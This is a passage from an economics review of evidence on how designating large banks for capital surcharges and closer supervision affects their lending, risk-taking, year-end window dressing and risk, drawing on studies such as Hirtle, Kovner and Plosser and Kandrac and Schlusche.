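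*Impact of higher capital buffers on banks' lending and risk-taking* (Cappelletti, Ponte Marques and Varraso, 2024) compares designated and undesignated banks, using confidential supervisory data on about 1,300 banks from the end of 2014 to the end of 2017. The comparison had to allow for supervisors' discretion, because a bank's score did not fully determine whether it was designated. In the first round, supervisors used their judgement to add 17 banks, 11 of them German, and left a few banks above the threshold undesignated.

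When supervisors can also designate banks below the threshold, economists use a fuzzy regression discontinuity, which divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the chance of designation. Suppose supervisors have designated every bank just above the threshold and one in five just below it, and lending growth is four percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it. The chance of designation jumps by 80 percentage points, so the estimated effect of designation is to lower lending growth by four divided by 0.8, or five percentage points.

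Cappelletti and colleagues found no sign that banks had deliberately kept their scores below the threshold. The number of banks does not jump at the threshold, and banks on either side of it had similar capital ratios and other characteristics. Banks would also have had difficulty targeting a particular score, because it depends partly on what the country's other banks do.

In the year of the first designations, the designated banks lent less to households and to financial firms than banks just below the threshold. Their lending to other companies did not change significantly. The designated banks also did not clearly take less risk. In one version of the calculation, their loans to financial firms became riskier, but that result disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences between banks and countries.

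Cappelletti and colleagues describe the fall in lending as 0.2 percentage points for households and 1.3 for financial firms, in response to about half a percentage point of extra capital. But they measured lending as the change in its logarithm, so their estimates of -0.193 and -1.276 mean falls of about 18% and 72%. Falls that large are hard to believe, especially as seven countries did not plan to impose any surcharge until after 2016.

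The short-term estimates call for caution for other reasons too. The estimate for households uses only 60 observations, some from banks as far as 732 points above the threshold, although the calculation gives distant banks less weight. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly being above the threshold predicts designation, is 7.6 for households and 8.5 for financial firms, below the usual rule of thumb of 10. Cappelletti and colleagues acknowledge that their charts show no clear break in lending at the threshold. The estimates probably have the right direction, but the size of the effects is very uncertain.

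The medium-term comparison covers the same banks quarter by quarter over the two years to the end of 2017. In this period, there was no longer a gap in lending to any of the three kinds of borrower. Instead, the average risk weight on household loans fell at the designated banks relative to banks just below the threshold, in every version of the calculation.

This sequence makes sense because the quickest way to raise a capital ratio is to lend less, while with more time a bank can build up capital from its profits and be more selective about its borrowers. It also matches the studies of syndicated loans, where lending fell in the year after the announcement but showed no overall change over 2010-18, while its risk declined. Because the results agree across different banks, loans and methods, together they are better evidence than any single estimate.

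But a lower risk weight doesn't always mean a safer loan. Under the standard EU rules, an ordinary loan to a household has a weight of 75% and one secured on a home has a weight of 35%, while many large banks calculate weights with their own models. A bank can lower its average risk weight by finding safer borrowers, taking more collateral or revising a model. Cappelletti and colleagues found no substantial rise in collateral, and they attribute the lower weights to stricter lending standards and better risk management, helped by a growing economy. But a bank that has to meet a higher capital ratio benefits from lower risk weights whether or not its loans are safer. The share of those loans that went bad in later years would be a better test of whether lending had become safer.

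The estimates also apply mainly to banks near the threshold, which are mid-sized national lenders. Because thresholds differ between countries, the researchers could estimate effects at higher scores by comparing similarly scored banks that one country would designate and another would not. The effect on household lending seemed to weaken as banks got larger. This gives some reason to expect a smaller effect at a G-SIB, but the data quickly become sparse, and one of the four household estimates uses only three observations.

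### Other explanations for the differences

Comparisons of G-SIBs are limited by the small number of these banks, which no statistical technique can fix. Only 33 banks were on the list at some point between 2013 and 2018, so dividing them by profitability leaves 16 or 17 in each half. If three of the 29 banks on the first list had shrunk by 40% for reasons unrelated to designation, the group's average growth would have fallen by about four percentage points. Using thousands of loan records doesn't remove this weakness, because all the loans from one bank depend on that bank's fortunes.

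The FSB also chose these banks because they were unlike the others. In the years before the list, customer loans made up 44% of assets at the G-SIBs in Violon and colleagues' sample and 57% at the other banks. A bad period for trading would therefore hurt the G-SIBs more, even without designation. The two groups did move differently in several of those years, mostly during the crisis of 2007-09. Violon and colleagues adjusted for this with a variable that takes the same value for every bank in a given year, which cannot remove the effect of a shock that hit the G-SIBs harder. They also paired each G-SIB with the most similar unlisted bank and got much the same results, which is more reassuring, although no unlisted bank is very similar to JPMorgan.

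The Basel III rules for all banks can also distort the comparison. G-SIBs raised the share of their assets held as cash or central bank reserves by 2.3 percentage points more than other banks did. One of the rules required banks to hold more assets that they could sell quickly, and G-SIBs had to add more because they started with less cash. A difference-in-differences estimate would count that extra increase as an effect of designation.

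The European Banking Authority demanded more capital from large European banks in 2011, and most of the banks on the first list of designated banks were European. Comparing loans to the same company controls for differences in borrowers' demand, but not for this pressure on lenders. The study of national thresholds is less vulnerable to this problem, because a rule that applies equally to banks above and below a threshold does not affect the difference between them.

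Banks may change their lending before they are officially designated, which makes it hard to choose a starting point for comparison. Suppose a bank lends €100 billion, cuts this to €95 billion when a newspaper names it in a leaked list in 2009, and cuts it again to €90 billion after the official list of 2011. A study that starts just before the official list will find only the second €5 billion cut. Degryse and colleagues argue that studies which ignore the leak therefore underestimate the effect of designation. Their results are consistent with this, but the banks missing from the leaked list may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

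Dating the change too early causes a similar error. Goel and colleagues searched the annual reports of the 33 G-SIBs and the 12 highest-scoring unlisted banks for references to the framework. The G-SIBs discussed it noticeably more from 2014, and the context of these references suggested that most of them began to act on it in 2015. In its report for 2015, for instance, JPMorgan mentions "dramatic actions to reduce our G-SIB capital surcharge". If 2015 is right, a study that treats 2012 to 2014 as years of full effect will underestimate the framework's effect.

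The dates may differ because banks can turn down a syndicated loan within weeks but need years to sell a business. Violon and colleagues tried several starting dates, and their results hardly changed. The result therefore does not depend on their choice of 2011, but without a clear break at designation, the slowdown could also be due to another gradual change.

### Where the business went

Studies that compare different banks' loans to the same company are the most distorted by borrowers moving from listed to unlisted banks. Suppose a company borrows €100 million from a listed bank and €100 million from an unlisted one. If it moves €3 million from the listed bank to the unlisted one, the study will report a gap of 6%, although the listed bank's loan has fallen by only 3% and the company's total borrowing has not changed. Comparisons of banks just above and below a national threshold have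 the same weakness, since a bank just below the threshold is an obvious alternative for customers of a bank just above it.

There is good evidence that lending moves from designated banks to other banks. Favara and colleagues found that other banks replaced the credit that US G-SIBs withdrew. In the international data, risky companies that depended on G-SIBs grew more slowly than similar companies, so replacement was probably incomplete there. Full replacement is good for the companies, but it exposes the public to risk held by banks with lower capital requirements and less supervision. That could still be an improvement, because several small failures are easier to manage than one enormous one, but it depends on whether the smaller banks would fail at the same time.

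All six studies take the choice of designated banks as given, and none observes what supervisors did, so they provide no direct evidence on selection or delivery. They mainly measure conduct. Favara and colleagues come closer to measuring the threat by following the borrowers to their new lenders, but knowing who holds the loans does not show how much harm they could do.

Goel and colleagues come closest to measuring the threat these banks pose. They combined each bank's score with its market-implied risk of default to approximate how much it adds to system-wide risk. That contribution fell significantly at the less profitable G-SIBs and rose slightly, but not significantly, at the more profitable ones. Systemic importance also became somewhat less concentrated across their sample. These results suggest that the threat fell modestly, at least while times were good.

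The 2024 version of the study adds evidence from the pandemic, when systemic risk rose more at the more profitable G-SIBs than at the others. The three economists infer that these banks' profits came at least partly from exposure to rare but severe losses. If they are right, some of the business that the weaker G-SIBs gave up went to other G-SIBs that were more dangerous in a crisis than their profits had suggested.

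## How firms behave near a threshold

A bank whose score falls from 236 to 229 saves as much capital as one whose score falls from 320 to 229, while a bank whose score falls from 320 to 240 saves nothing. The incentive to cut a score is therefore strongest near a threshold. A bank will look for the cheapest way to lower its score, but the score only approximates the harm the bank's failure would do, so the cheapest way may not reduce that harm.

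Some cuts cost a bank very little because they need to be in place only on the reporting date. Ten of the 12 indicators that made up the score before 2021 come from the bank's balance sheet on the last day of its financial year. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, calculate that these ten account for nearly 87% of the score. Because scores are shares, a bank that cuts its own figures raises other banks' scores, which gives them more reason to cut theirs.

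### A lower bucket by New Year

Privately negotiated derivatives are well suited to lowering a bank's score. The score counts them at their notional amount, the sum from which the two parties calculate what they owe each other. Two banks that swap interest payments on €100 million never exchange the €100 million itself. A bank with two such swaps that offset each other can cancel both, which removes €200 million from its notional total and hardly changes what it stands to lose.

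Suppose a bank has a score of 236 at the end of November, which means a surcharge of 1.5%. It holds €30 trillion of the €600 trillion of derivatives in the whole sample, so it scores 500 on that indicator, which has a weight of one-fifteenth in the overall score. In December the bank cancels €7.5 trillion of contracts or lets them expire. Its share falls to 22.5 out of 592.5, about 3.8%, and its indicator score falls to 380. That drop of 120 points lowers the overall score by eight points to 228 at the end of the year, which reduces the surcharge to 1%. With €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs €2.5 billion less capital. It starts signing new contracts in January and holds €30 trillion again by March.

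The sums are realistic for the largest dealers. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, put the world total for derivatives at €634 trillion in mid-2022. They also note that derivatives count towards five other indicators, so a real bank could probably drop to a lower bucket with a smaller cut.

### Real cuts, temporary cuts and new labels

The bank could instead have given up the €7.5 trillion of contracts for good, which is closer to what the surcharge is meant to encourage. Giving up business for the reporting date and taking it back afterwards is called window dressing. A bank can also keep the business and change only how it reports it. For example, the score counts securities that a bank holds for trading or has available for sale, but not those it intends to hold to maturity. If a bank classifies its next €10 billion of bonds as held to maturity instead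 of available for sale, its score is lower even though it owns the same bonds.

Relabelling has precedents elsewhere in financial regulation. *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) cites research on large German banks that systematically underestimated default risk in the models that set their capital requirements, and on insurers that moved business into less regulated companies within the same group.

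Year-end figures show a fall in all of these cases. Figures from the months before and after reveal a temporary cut, because the measure drops in December and recovers in the new year. To detect relabelling, a researcher has to look at the neighbouring categories. If available-for-sale securities fall by €10 billion and held-to-maturity securities rise by €10 billion, the bank probably hasn't reduced its holdings. Business that has moved to a sister company should still appear in the whole group's accounts, if those accounts cover the sister company.

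Even a permanent cut may benefit the public little. A bank that cancels its offsetting swaps and never replaces them permanently lowers its notional total. This makes the bank simpler to wind down, but its potential losses stay much the same. A researcher who wants to know whether the danger fell needs a measure of it that is not part of the score.

### Growth from one December to the next

If banks make lasting cuts to avoid a higher surcharge, their growth should slow as they approach a threshold. Migueis and Peirce (2025), in *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*, tested this with the Basel indicators for 2013 to 2021. They excluded banks that started a year with a score below 100, since none of those passed 130 the year after. The remaining sample was 276 bank-years from 40 banks.

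They counted a bank as close to a threshold if its score was within about 5% of it. In the bucket from 130 to 229, a bank that scored between 130 and 135.8 was close to a lower surcharge, and one that scored about 219 or more was close to a higher one. They then estimated how growth in each of 12 indicators over the following year differed at banks close to a threshold.

Banks close to a higher surcharge increased their trading and available-for-sale securities by an estimated 18.7 percentage points less than they otherwise would have, after allowing for permanent differences between banks. Without that allowance, the estimate is 5.2 points and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but two other effects appear. Claims on other financial firms grew 7.7 points more slowly at these banks, and underwriting also grew more slowly.

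There are good reasons to doubt the 18.7-point figure. Only 36 of the 276 bank-years were close to a higher surcharge, and growth in these securities is erratic, with a standard deviation of 63 percentage points and one case in which holdings grew by more than 700% in a year. The two versions of the calculation give 48 estimates for the thresholds, of which six are significant at the 10% level, while about five would be significant by chance alone.

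Two of the six are unlikely to be due to chance. One is the slower growth in claims on other financial firms. The other is that banks that had only just entered a bucket increased their total exposures 3.9 points faster than others. This is the opposite of what we would expect if banks were trying to avoid the threshold, since a small cut would have taken them back out of the bucket. Migueis and Peirce suggest that these banks had crossed the threshold as part of a plan to keep growing.

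They found no effect on growth in the overall score, which they calculated with the sample totals fixed at their 2013 values so that other banks' changes would not affect it. They also found no effect on SRISK, an estimate of how much capital a bank would lack in a future crisis. For the eight US G-SIBs, they had at most 40 observations. In one version of the calculation, these banks' trading and available-for-sale securities grew 15.2 points more slowly near a higher surcharge, while in the other, the securities the banks had issued grew 20.3 points faster.

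Migueis and Peirce call their evidence limited and warn that most of the effects are statistically weak and do not hold up across specifications. Their caution seems right, since the study gives little reason to believe that the thresholds led banks to make lasting cuts. A surcharge could still restrain all designated banks equally, wherever they are in their buckets, and this method would not detect it.

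The method would also miss most window dressing. A bank that cuts its derivatives by a quarter every December shows the same growth from one December to the next as a bank that never cuts them. Even if the 18.7 points are real, they could reflect relabelling, because the indicator does not show whether a bank bought fewer bonds or classified them as held-to-maturity.

### The dip at the end of the year

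Supervisors collect many of the same figures every quarter, which makes the dips visible. Behn and colleagues used such data to approximate the scores of 97 euro-area banks through the year, from the third quarter of 2014 to the end of 2017. Several countries' bank levies and the contributions to the EU's fund for failing banks also depend on year-end balance sheets and could also cause a dip, so the researchers compared banks that report to the Basel exercise with banks that do not.

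In the fourth quarter, banks outside the exercise lowered their scores by an average of 0.3 points, banks in the exercise that were not G-SIBs by 3.4, and the eight G-SIBs by 11.6. Among banks in the exercise, those close to a threshold cut their scores by about eight points more than the rest. This second comparison is more telling, because a levy gives a bank no reason to care whether its score is near 230.

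Garcia and colleagues studied 166 banks across the EU from the end of 2014 to early 2020. The G-SIBs' scores fell by nearly 20 points on average at year-end, and some fell by more than 70. Without these dips, up to 13 banks would have faced tougher treatment in at least one year, three by joining the list and ten by being placed in a higher bucket. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the dips saved the 13 banks more than €31 billion of capital a year.

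The figure of 13 is on the high side of their estimates. It comes from comparing approximate scores for September and March with the official score for December, so the approximation may account for part of the gap. When they approximated the December score in the same way, nine banks remained. When they also assumed that the whole sample's activity had shrunk by 15% in the fourth quarter, five remained. But banks trim their balance sheets at the end of every quarter, so comparing one quarter-end with another understates the dips.

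These data also separate temporary from lasting changes. Most of the banks had a higher score both before and after the year-end, and several repeated the pattern year after year. One bank's score was in a higher bucket in September but not in the following March, so the bank may simply have shrunk. Two others were in a higher bucket only in March, which could reflect ordinary growth.

Naylor and colleagues have the best evidence that the surcharge itself causes the dips. Their study, a Basel Committee working paper, covers 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, so it includes data on the same banks from before the surcharge took effect in 2016. They compared banks that could expect to be just below a threshold with banks above or far from one. Before 2016, the two groups cut their derivatives by similar amounts at year-end. Afterwards, the banks just below a threshold cut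 them much more.

By one estimate, the framework accounts for about €30 trillion of the nearly €70 trillion year-end fall in derivatives. The rest would have happened anyway, so treating the whole fall as gaming would more than double the apparent size of the problem. The result for repos, short-term loans in which one party sells a security and agrees to buy it back, is less certain because it depends on the method used to account for differences in the banks' business models.

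A bank can't calculate its score exactly in December, because the score depends on exchange rates and on what other banks do. The banks just below a threshold seem to have allowed for this by aiming for a comfortable margin. Banks bound by a national surcharge rather than the international one window-dressed their figures less, which is consistent with the international surcharge being the motive. Garcia and colleagues found the same in the EU. They explain that a bank with a large share of its home market has little room to lower its national score, which may be why Cappelletti and colleagues saw no bunching below the national thresholds.

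The studies disagree about derivatives. Behn and colleagues found no significant year-end cut in derivatives and suspect that banks reduce them at every quarter-end. But their data stop in 2017, and Garcia and colleagues found that the year-end cuts grew in later years. According to Garcia and colleagues' summary, Berry, Khan and Rezende found that derivatives were the main item that G-SIBs in the United States cut at year-end relative to other banks, and that the cuts had grown since the framework began.

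### Averages instead of snapshots

The obvious remedy is to score banks on their average activity over the year. If the bank in the example cut its derivatives by €7.5 trillion for one month in 12, its average would fall by about €0.6 trillion and its score by less than one point. To lose eight points, it would have to maintain the cut all year. Averaging would also correct for ordinary seasonal swings. *Policy options for addressing window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023) treats these swings as a distortion alongside window dressing.

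Earlier experience suggests that averaging reduces window dressing. A 1992 study of US banks, cited by Garcia and colleagues, found that greater use of quarterly averages had eliminated much of the window dressing of capital ratios. Behn and colleagues note that banks' repo activity falls more sharply at quarter-ends in Europe, where one capital rule used end-of-quarter figures, than in places where the same rule used averages.

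In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed basing the G-SIB indicators on averages. It asked for views on averaging month-end, quarter-end or daily figures and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. The 2025 list did not yet reflect the change, because the Committee based that year's assessment on data from the end of 2024.

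In the United States, the Federal Reserve's proposed *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) would replace most year-end figures with averages of daily or monthly values. Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, derivatives and trading securities would mostly use daily values, because banks can adjust these most easily. The comment period ended on 18 June 2026, and the Federal Reserve does not appear to have issued a final rule.

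The proposal would also narrow the score bands for the second score that US G-SIBs must calculate. This score uses fixed weights and counts short-term borrowing instead of substitutability, and the bank must meet whichever surcharge is higher. Suppose a band shrinks from 100 points to 20 and the step in the surcharge from 0.5 percentage points to 0.1. The reward for crossing each threshold falls by four-fifths, but there are five times as many thresholds, so every bank is close to one. Narrower bands would therefore spread the incentive to manage the score more evenly without removing it, which makes the averages the more important change.

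Another part of the proposal could mislead researchers because it would lower banks' scores even if the banks themselves did not change. The eight US banks' second scores rose by 18% between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their Basel scores fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve attributes the gap to fixed weights that were not adjusted for inflation and economic growth, and would divide most of them by 1.2. Leaving aside the part for short-term borrowing, a score of 600 would immediately become 500. Researchers who compare scores from before and after the change would have to recalculate them all with the same weights.

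### Growth and mergers around asset lines

A threshold for total assets makes window dressing harder, because a bank can't cancel a quarter of its mortgages in December and make them again in January. The threshold gives a bank just below it a reason to grow more slowly, sell loans or postpone an acquisition. A bank with $48 billion in assets that was growing by 8% a year would have crossed the original Dodd-Frank threshold of $50 billion within a year.

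A bank that has to cross a size threshold has a reason to grow well past it. Suppose the stricter rules cost $60 million a year, whatever the bank's size. They would cost a bank with $50 billion in assets 0.12% of its assets, but a bank with $75 billion only 0.08%. A merger that takes a bank straight from $48 billion to $75 billion spreads that cost over more assets. A size threshold can keep some banks smaller than they would otherwise have been and make others larger.

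These predictions follow from the incentive, but none of the studies above tests them, because those studies cover the surcharge thresholds. If the predictions are right, there should have been unusually many banks just below $50 billion in the years after 2010 and few just above it, and the mergers that took banks past $50 billion should have been unusually large. The pattern should have faded after Congress raised the threshold in 2018. A researcher could check this with banks' quarterly assets and a list of mergers, using the years before 2010 to estimate how many banks of each size there would have been without the rule.

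The researcher would also have to check, as with the G-SIBs, whether competitors took over the loans these banks sold or declined to make. Current US rules complicate the test because a bank with less than $250 billion in assets can still face the stricter standards if it has $75 billion of short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure. A bank could stay below the asset threshold but cross one of the others, or reduce one of these items while its total assets keep growing.

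## What happens when supervision is added or withdrawn

The studies of designated banks estimate the combined effect of all the requirements that come with designation, and extra capital is a large part of these. The laws and bills that single out AI developers require audits and reporting but impose no capital requirement, so the closest banking evidence for them comes from banks that were subject to the same rules as others but received more or less supervision.

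Supervision here means what officials do at a particular bank, such as reading its internal reports, questioning its managers and telling it what to fix. Simply comparing closely and loosely supervised banks gives the wrong answer about its effects, because supervisors spend more time on troubled banks. In Federal Reserve records from 2006 to 2014, banks that took up more supervisory hours had more bad loans, more volatile earnings and slower growth. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, therefore looked for differences in supervisory attention that were unrelated to risk.

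### Large banks in small districts

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies through 12 regional Reserve Banks, each responsible for the companies headquartered in its district. The district boundaries date from a 1913 law, so some districts now contain several giant banks and others none. At the end of 2014, the fifth-largest company in the St Louis district had $11.6 billion in assets, while the companies ranked sixth to tenth in the Chicago district averaged $11.4 billion. Hirtle and her co-authors expected each Reserve Bank to concentrate on the largest companies in its own district, which would give a bank in St Louis more attention than a similar bank in Chicago.

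Supervisors' time records support this. Top-ranked companies, defined as the five largest in each district and any others close in size to the fifth, received at least twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity, performance and confidential safety ratings would predict. An earlier summary on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), put the difference at only 15% to 50%, so the amount of extra attention is less certain than the fact that it exists.

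To estimate the effect of this attention, Hirtle and colleagues compared each top-ranked company with two lower-ranked companies in other districts, matched on size, complexity, type of business and share of local deposits, using data from 1991 to 2014. The share of loans that were bad was about 0.48 percentage points lower at the top-ranked companies, a quarter below the level at their matches. This difference is only borderline significant, and it weakens when the researchers allow for conditions in each district. The evidence on volatility is stronger. At the top-ranked companies, the return on assets varied about 40% less, and the share of bad loans also fluctuated less.

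The benefits appeared mostly in bad times. The two groups had similar loan losses in ordinary years, but the top-ranked companies did better in the downturns of the early 1990s, 2001 and 2007-09. Researchers who studied only a few calm years could easily conclude that supervision had no effect.

Profits were similar in the two groups, and neither loans nor assets grew significantly more slowly at the top-ranked companies. Capital ratios did not differ clearly either, so extra capital cannot explain the steadier results. Average risk weights were also similar, so one of the regulators' standard measures of risk would not have shown the difference.

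Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours reduce the volatility of a bank's earnings by 9% to 10%. Without the extra hours, a bank would need additional equity worth 1.4% to 1.8% of its assets to be equally far from default, though they don't propose trading capital for supervision. One weakness of this comparison is that it measures distance from default by how many standard deviations profits would have to fall to wipe out a bank's equity. Their figures imply an average of nearly 28, and the events that bring down a bank lie far outside the ordinary variation in profits. The sample had too few failures to test the effect of supervision on them directly.

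Accounting does not seem to explain the top-ranked companies' steadier earnings. A bank can smooth its profits by setting aside more for bad loans in good years and less in bad ones, but these companies' provisions stayed closer to what their loan losses would predict. Their share prices were also less volatile in the analysis that allows for district conditions. However, they promised customers more credit that the customers had not yet drawn, which may have exposed them to sudden demands for cash.

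Being a leading regional bank may itself make a company cautious, because a bank with loyal depositors and little competition has valuable future profits to protect. This explanation is harder to rule out. The results held when the researchers also matched companies on recent profits, growth and market value relative to book value, which should capture some of this advantage. But they could not follow the same bank as its rank changed, because 96% of top-ranked companies keep that status from one quarter to the next.

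The study doesn't show what supervisors did to make banks safer. Top-ranked companies did not receive more formal warnings and were no more likely to have a chief risk officer or a risk committee. Frequent conversations may have been enough, or risk managers may have gained influence because supervisors asked for their work. Formal action may also help, since Delis and co-authors, whose work Liberty Street Economics summarises, found that bank risk fell after public enforcement actions.

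### Hours as a measure of delivery

Supervisory hours are a direct check on whether a regime delivers the oversight it promises. If a regulator spends no more time on a firm after designating it, the designation has changed little about the firm's supervision. The raw number of hours is a poor test, though, because regulators would spend more time on a large or troubled firm even without designating it.

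The same study shows how to set a benchmark. Its model predicts the supervisory hours a bank receives from characteristics such as size, complexity and performance, and explains about 53% of the variation. A bank with twice the assets of another gets about 95% more hours if the two are otherwise alike. Hirtle and colleagues note that this agrees with a theoretical model by Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend. Doubling the number of legal entities in a group adds about 28% to its hours.

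The safety rating matters even more. The Federal Reserve rates banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). By the model's estimates, a bank rated 3 gets nearly four times as many hours as an otherwise similar bank rated 1, and a bank rated 5 gets more than seven times as many. Hirtle and colleagues describe the increase as two to three times, but their coefficients are differences in logarithms, which convert to the larger figures given here. A researcher could use such a model to predict the hours a designated firm would have received without designation, and count only the excess as oversight that designation added.

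Hours measure how much time supervisors spend, but not how well they use it. An experienced examiner may quickly find a problem that a trainee would miss even with much more time. The Federal Reserve data also leave out the hours of staff at its Washington headquarters and time that supervisors did not assign to a particular bank. Hours are not directly reported for about 40% of the observations, mostly those for smaller banks whose supervisors each cover a group of banks.

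If a Reserve Bank has a fixed staff, spending extra hours on its largest bank leaves fewer hours for the others. The comparison with lower-ranked banks then reflects both the benefit of added attention and the harm from lost attention. A designation regime without new staff would have the same problem, because unlisted firms could become riskier while listed ones became safer.

### Two field supervisors for nearly 500 institutions

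A sudden loss of staff gives a cleaner test than a permanent difference in rank. In 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank responsible for five southern and south-western states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, officially for better transport links. It supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly lent to home buyers. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate, and most of those who stayed were clerical or junior staff. Only two field supervisors remained to cover nearly 500 institutions.

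*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that the number of examinations per institution fell by 28%, and that many of the remaining ones took less than a day instead of several days. The district also lost more of its supervisors than of its examiners. Examiners in this system mostly checked the accounts for breaches of the rules, while supervisors judged the quality of loans and managers and could press a board to make changes.

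Kandrac and Schlusche compared the district's federally chartered institutions, about 170 of them, with those elsewhere, which were subject to the same federal rules. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property, land and construction loans, and subsidiaries that could do business the institutions themselves could not. Congress had recently given the institutions more freedom to make such investments, and few of their managers had experience with them. In the year before the relocation, the share had moved in parallel in the two groups. Afterwards, it rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the affected district, on average, and the gap exceeded seven points by the end of 1985.

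Seven points was a large difference for institutions with so little capital. Their tangible net worth, which excludes assets such as goodwill, averaged less than 1% of assets. If the extra investments lost a seventh of their value, the loss would equal 1% of assets and wipe out the average institution's tangible net worth.

In early 1986, the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, which gave each institution at most about three weeks of one person's time. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year's level, and extra risk stopped growing. This suggests that a fairly small amount of supervision can have a large effect when there was almost none before. But oil prices also collapsed in those months, which could have ended a property boom in Texas even without the added supervision.

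Oil is a less convincing explanation for the earlier rise in risk. Institutions in Arkansas, where oil contributed less than 2% of output on average, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. The result is much the same when Texas is excluded. Commercial banks in the affected district, which had different supervisors, did not show the same pattern. Better-capitalised institutions increased their risk as much as weaker ones, so the rise was not just a last gamble by institutions that were nearly insolvent.

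The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), reports that the affected institutions were more likely to fail and that their failures cost more. Insolvent institutions stayed open longer, and more of their bad assets ended up with the public insurance fund. This is some of the best evidence that supervision reduces harm to outsiders as well as risky conduct, but it comes from a single event in one district, soon after deregulation had opened up new ways to take risks.

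### The release of 2018

A 2018 US law raised the asset threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, which lets researchers study what happens when firms leave a regime. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) compares 20 bank holding companies whose assets fell between the old and new thresholds with 71 that had $10 billion to $50 billion in assets. Its difference-in-differences estimates run from the start of 2015 to the first quarter of 2020.

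| Outcome | Change at released banks relative to the others | Sample average | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly growth of risk-weighted assets | +1.95 percentage points | 2.5% | Strong |
| Assets 30 to 89 days overdue, as a share of all assets | +0.04 points | 0.35% | Borderline |
| Assets at least 90 days overdue or no longer earning interest, as a share of all assets | +0.03 points | 0.68% | None |
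| Return on equity | +0.24 points | 2.3% | Moderate |
| Compliance expenses, as a share of non-interest costs | -0.85 points | 5.8% | Moderate |
| Market value relative to book value | +0.19 | 1.37 | Strong |

Much of the first result, which amounts to about eight percentage points a year, may reflect growth rather than the rise in risk that Chronopoulos and colleagues take it to be. A bank that adds 2% to every kind of asset also raises its risk-weighted assets by 2%, although its mix of assets is no riskier. The assets on the balance sheet that count towards the measure grew 1.75 points a quarter faster at the released banks than at other banks. The released banks also shifted somewhat towards riskier business. Their assets with a 100% risk weight grew 3.3 points faster, while those with weights of 20% and 50% showed no clear change.

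The fall in the capital ratio is easier to interpret, because a lower ratio leaves a bank with a smaller cushion against losses whether it made riskier loans or grew faster than its capital. The released banks' ratio of Tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets fell by about 1.4% a quarter relative to the other banks. At that rate, a ratio that would otherwise have stayed at 12% would fall to about 10.7% after eight quarters.

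The study found little increase in overdue loans, but new loans take time to go bad, and the economy was strong for most of the period. The data end three years before the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Two market measures, the volatility of bank shares and their expected losses on the worst days for the stock market, rose at the released banks. These measures are less reliable because the sample includes the market crash of March 2020, which may have hit larger banks harder. The pandemic can't explain the growth in risk-weighted assets, which appears even in a shorter comparison of four quarters before and after the law.

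The gain in profit contrasts with the finding that extra supervisory hours did not reduce banks' profits. The two results are compatible because the 2018 law removed expensive work besides meetings with supervisors. The released banks got relief from running their own stress tests, preparing resolution plans, reporting credit exposures and following some liquidity rules. But the estimate of compliance costs is rough. It covers all spending on data processing, accounting, auditing and consultants, so a bank that bought a cheaper computer system would appear to have saved on compliance.

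The study cannot isolate the effect of supervision because the law eased several requirements at once. It is closer to a test of removing designation as a whole. The treatment was also uneven, because the Federal Reserve could reimpose requirements on the larger released banks. The law affected some banks in the comparison group too, since a bank with $48 billion in assets no longer had to worry about crossing $50 billion. Leaving out banks between $35 billion and $50 billion changes the main estimate only slightly, from 1.95 to 2.06 points.

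The estimates also passed two placebo tests, one using a false date for the law and the other choosing at random which banks to treat as released. These tests make a chance result less likely, but any other change in 2018 that favoured banks with more than $50 billion would still look like an effect of the law. Because only 20 banks were released, a few that had already planned to expand could account for a good part of the estimated effect.

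*Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk*, another version of the same study, reports that risk rose less at banks with stronger internal governance. If so, the effect of withdrawing oversight depends partly on the firm's own controls. The study measured governance with a commercial rating, though, and well-governed banks may differ from others in ways the rating doesn't capture.

### More staff and larger banks

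The staffing studies cover only part of the possible range. The move to Dallas cut supervision from its normal level to almost nothing, and the district comparison covers roughly a doubling of hours. The estimate for 20% more hours mostly comes from scaling down that larger difference, which assumes that each additional hour does about the same good. None of the studies includes a fivefold increase, and examiners added to an already large team at a bank would probably find less than the first ones did.

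Hirtle and colleagues report that Rezende and Wu, using a regression discontinuity, found lower loan losses and higher profits at banks that the law required supervisors to examine more often. Two studies of supervisory office closures found that banks took more risk and earned less after nearby supervisors left. Because studies with such different designs agree, the evidence that supervision reduces risk at ordinary banks is fairly convincing.

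It is much less clear how far this applies to the largest firms. The biggest matched top-ranked company in the district study had just under $100 billion in assets, while the largest US bank holding company had $2.6 trillion. The study also excluded companies with more than 7.5% of their assets in trading, a business that many G-SIBs depend on. The savings institutions were far smaller, and the 2018 study excluded every bank above $250 billion.

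Supervisors may achieve less at a giant bank because they have more to understand and the bank has more influence over them. The district study is weak evidence that the type of business also matters, since extra attention made no difference to bad consumer loans. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that lenders decide on consumer loans mostly by credit score, which leaves supervisors less to add. But income from fees and trading was steadier at the closely supervised companies, so the benefit extended beyond lending.

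More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because the largest banks have no suitable comparison. Researchers can compare a $12 billion bank in St Louis with a bank of similar size in Chicago that supervisors watch less closely, but a $2.6 trillion bank is at the top of its district and has no such counterpart in another.

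## What economic models and market prices say about designated firms

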